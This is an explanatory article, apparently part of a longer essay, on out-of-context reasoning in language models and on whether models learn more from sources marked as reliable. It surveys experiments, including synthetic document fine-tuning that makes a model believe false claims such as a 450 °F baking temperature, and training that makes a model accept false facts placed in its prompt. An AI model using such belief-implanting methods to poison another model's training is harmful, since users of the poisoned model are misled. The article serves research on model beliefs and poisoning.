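### From learning to reasoning

By their definition, a model M does "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if a training document d influences its output M(x) on a prompt x, where the connection between d and x is not obvious and takes a real understanding of both to see. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on documents about invented chatbots. Some documents stated that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent's AI would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned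 neither Pangolin nor German, so to reply in German a model had to combine the two kinds of document without writing out any intermediate steps. This was hard for the models of 2023, the best of which scored 9% across seven such tasks.

Berglund and colleagues don't define "sophisticated" rigorously, and they concede that essentially all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree. Owain Evans, the main writer of their paper, later offered a simpler definition in a primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). He writes that out-of-context reasoning is when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning is not in the context window (the text the model is processing). For example, a user asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells the model to answer immediately. If it answers "Camilo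 José Cela", it has presumably worked out internally that she was born in 1989.

The 2023 term, out-of-context learning, described cases where the prompt lacked a fact, namely the definition of xyz, whereas Evans's definition describes cases where the prompt lacks the reasoning. He therefore counts long arithmetic done in one go, such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), although the prompt contains every number. A model that answers "Cleopatra" when asked for the name of xyz fits the 2023 term, because it uses a training document that is absent from the prompt, but arguably not Evans's, because it only recalls a line. The ordinary questions in the Cambridge experiment fit both terms. To answer that xyz was a queen, the model has to combine the definition with what it already knows about Cleopatra.

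Evans also lists source reliability as an example of out-of-context reasoning, citing the ICML paper. His summary, which omits the "may" in the paper's title, is that a model is more likely to believe an assertion in its training data if it comes from a reliable source. This is roughly the effect that the preprint called meta-OCL, so Evans applies the old term "out-of-context" to a finding that the researchers had renamed.

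Evans credits Krasheninnikov and colleagues with the first paper to use "out-of-context", and writes that their work influenced the definition by Berglund and colleagues. For both points he cites the 2024 version, which no longer has the term in its title. His reference gives the 2024 title but lists only the preprint's four authors, leaving out Maharaj.

The term "out-of-context" outlasted its inventors' own use of it. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote in July 2024 that it had "stuck around in parts of the community", without explaining why. Timing must be part of the reason, since Berglund and colleagues borrowed the term while it was still current. Their new noun, "reasoning", probably helped too, because reasoning outside the prompt has a clear opposite in reasoning that the model writes down. They also tied the term to a practical worry, situational awareness. Evans's reading list on the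 subject now has about thirty papers.

"Implicit meta-learning" has not displaced the old term. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) has a passage headed "Implicit meta-learning", but explains the effect as a case of out-of-context abduction. Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that would explain one's observations. Here the observations are the answers in Stage 1, and the hypothesis is that one source is reliable and the other isn't. This fairly describes what a model has to work out in Stage 1, but it doesn't explain why that conclusion should change the effect of later parameter updates.

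### Two invented news outlets

Berglund and colleagues also ran an early test of learning from named sources. They invented sixty chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. The training data also contained unattributed descriptions of forty of the chatbots, which agreed with one outlet or the other, but for the remaining twenty it contained only the two conflicting descriptions. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data, they asked it what these twenty chatbots do.

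| Share of the forty chatbots on which TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other twenty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had thus learned which outlet had the better record and applied this to new cases, even when that record was far from perfect. This result predates the ICML title, but it is the closest thing to independent support for the title's claim.

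But unlike the Cambridge experiment, this test used a single round of training in which the model saw both outlets' reports on every chatbot. The model could have learned both equally well, and also learned to repeat TechNews's version whenever no outlet was mentioned. So the result shows that the model favored TechNews's version in its answers, but not necessarily that it learned that version better. When the researchers asked the model to act as the chatbots instead of describing them, the early results were inconclusive.

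### Credible people and institutions

In October 2025, another group tested the idea on text much more like ordinary documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a language model believe something false, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents as if the false claim were true, and the researchers then fine-tune the target model on them. In the standard setup, they used 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages to train Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model about 25 times the size of the main Cambridge one. They tried 24 false claims, usually one at a time, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

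They measured belief in three ways. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it maintained the claim when challenged. They also compared its internal activity on the claim with its activity on true statements it had already learned. These tests are much more demanding than asking what bgn did.

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues cite the ICML paper and ask whether it matters how credible the documents look. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite the finished documents in four ways:

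- with well-known, credible people and institutions in place of the fictional ones;
- with believable fictional people and institutions;
- with all affiliations and other marks of credibility removed;
- with everyday words in place of technical language.

The first three versions led to about the same level of belief. Models believed a claim attributed to famous experts no more than one attributed to nobody in particular. The fourth version lowered belief on some measures, especially on a test that gives the model highly technical accounts of the subject. Slocum and colleagues caution that this rewrite changed the documents more than the others did and often made them more generic, so they can't tell what caused the drop. The test itself may have contributed, since a model trained only on everyday wording would be less prepared for technical wording. Stating the false claim directly and keeping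 the documents consistent with its backstory clearly mattered.

This is a fairly insensitive test of credibility because it uses so much text. In these experiments, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the researchers used 40,000. A modest advantage for credible sources could easily disappear with that many documents. In Stage 2 of the Cambridge experiment, by contrast, each alias had a single line of text, which the model saw ten times. Comparing the four versions at around 2,000 documents would be more informative.

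### Documents that call their own claim false

Models also respond weakly to explicit warnings. In May 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported fine-tuning models on documents that present a claim and flag it as false. Belief in the claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when similar documents had no flags. Negation mostly worked when the claim itself was worded as a denial.

This makes it less convincing to explain the Cambridge result by saying that the model learns in Stage 1 that the unreliable tag means "the following is false". If a warning in plain English barely reduces what a model absorbs, a random string that has come to mean the same thing shouldn't reduce it much either. A tag that has come to mean "isn't" might, because the negation would be part of the claim itself. It's hard to tell which meaning the tag would have in a definition like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which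 has no verb and puts the tag right next to the alias.

### Do these results contradict the ICML paper?

The findings of Slocum and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues would contradict the claim that language models generally learn more from reliable sources. The ICML paper makes a narrower claim. Stage 1 of its experiment gave each tag a record of agreeing or disagreeing with the other training data. The two later experiments relied on cues whose meaning the models had already learned, such as a famous institution or the word "false", and nothing in the new training data rewarded the models for using these cues. This is an interpretation, and testing it would require an experiment that first gives real institutions a good or bad record and then fine-tunes the model on new documents from them.

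The interpretation also raises a problem for the claim in the ICML title. If ordinary training teaches models to favor Wikipedia over 4chan, a model should have learned by the end of pretraining that some institutions deserve more trust than others, and Slocum and colleagues should have found at least a small effect. Either pretraining doesn't teach this well, or the model learns it but doesn't apply it when it updates on new text.

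Pretraining might plausibly teach it badly. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that developers usually pretrain models on text without metadata (labels that describe each document, such as its web address). A model then has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. That would fit Slocum and colleagues' results, in which the only change that made a difference was a change of style.

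### Source labels in pretraining

If missing labels are the problem, developers could add them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models needed less data to reach the same performance when each document's web address was put in front of it during pretraining. Models also benefited from hashed addresses, which are meaningless strings much like the Cambridge tags. The paper concludes that the labels mainly group documents from the same source.

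However, the kind of label matters. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), web addresses and fine-grained scores for document quality each sped up pretraining, but coarse labels had no noticeable effect. With fine-grained labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Using both kinds of label at once didn't help further. The Cambridge tags were very coarse, since they divided all definitions into only two groups.

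These results do not show that the models trusted any source, because the researchers measured general performance on benchmarks, which a web address can improve simply by indicating what kind of text comes next. A model that expects recipes on a cooking site will predict them better, whether or not it comes to believe the oven temperatures in them.

Allen-Zhu and Li came closer in 2024, in work on how much knowledge a model can store. When they put a fixed string in front of useful training documents, the model answered questions about those documents better. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues note in the ICML paper, "useful" there meant that the data contained many documents on the same subject, not that the documents agreed with other data. The result supports the idea that models learn more from text marked as useful, but it does not address reliability. Neither this work nor any of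 the later studies described here repeats the two-stage experiment.

### Sources in a prompt

Models do pay attention to sources when the source and the claim are both in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They attributed the tables to made-up sources of different kinds, and asked the model which detail was correct. Their measure of source preference is

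SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. Subtracting the second term removes any preference the model would have had anyway, for instance because one answer sounded more natural. The researchers averaged the result over 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders.

Overall, the models preferred government sources, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues think models learn these preferences from training data that reflect human preferences.

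So the models had learned something about which sources people tend to believe. This makes a lack of knowledge from pretraining a less likely explanation for why the institutions in the synthetic documents had no effect. It seems more likely that a model can use such knowledge to choose between two claims in its prompt without that knowledge affecting how much it learns from a document. The comparison is loose, since Schuster and colleagues forced a choice between conflicting claims, whereas Slocum and colleagues trained on documents that all supported the same claim. Still, this explanation matches Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's distinction between using a tag's meaning in a prompt and updating differently because of it.

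Even in a prompt, repetition can outweigh the source. When one social media user's table appeared twice, the models preferred it to the government's. When a table appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's. The repeated text swayed them, rather than the number of people behind it. An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. This may be another reason famous names made so little difference among 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim.

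Training can also make a model more likely to treat a prompt's contents as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about false facts, each preceded by a special tag containing the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning their source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

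As in the Cambridge experiment, the model learned from one set of statements how to treat new statements with the same tag. Sutradhar and Roger included some true facts in the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Unlike the Cambridge model, theirs had the tag in its prompt when it answered and had not been trained on the new fact. When a user pushed back over several turns, the model gave up a fact from the prompt more readily than models fine-tuned on documents about that fact did.
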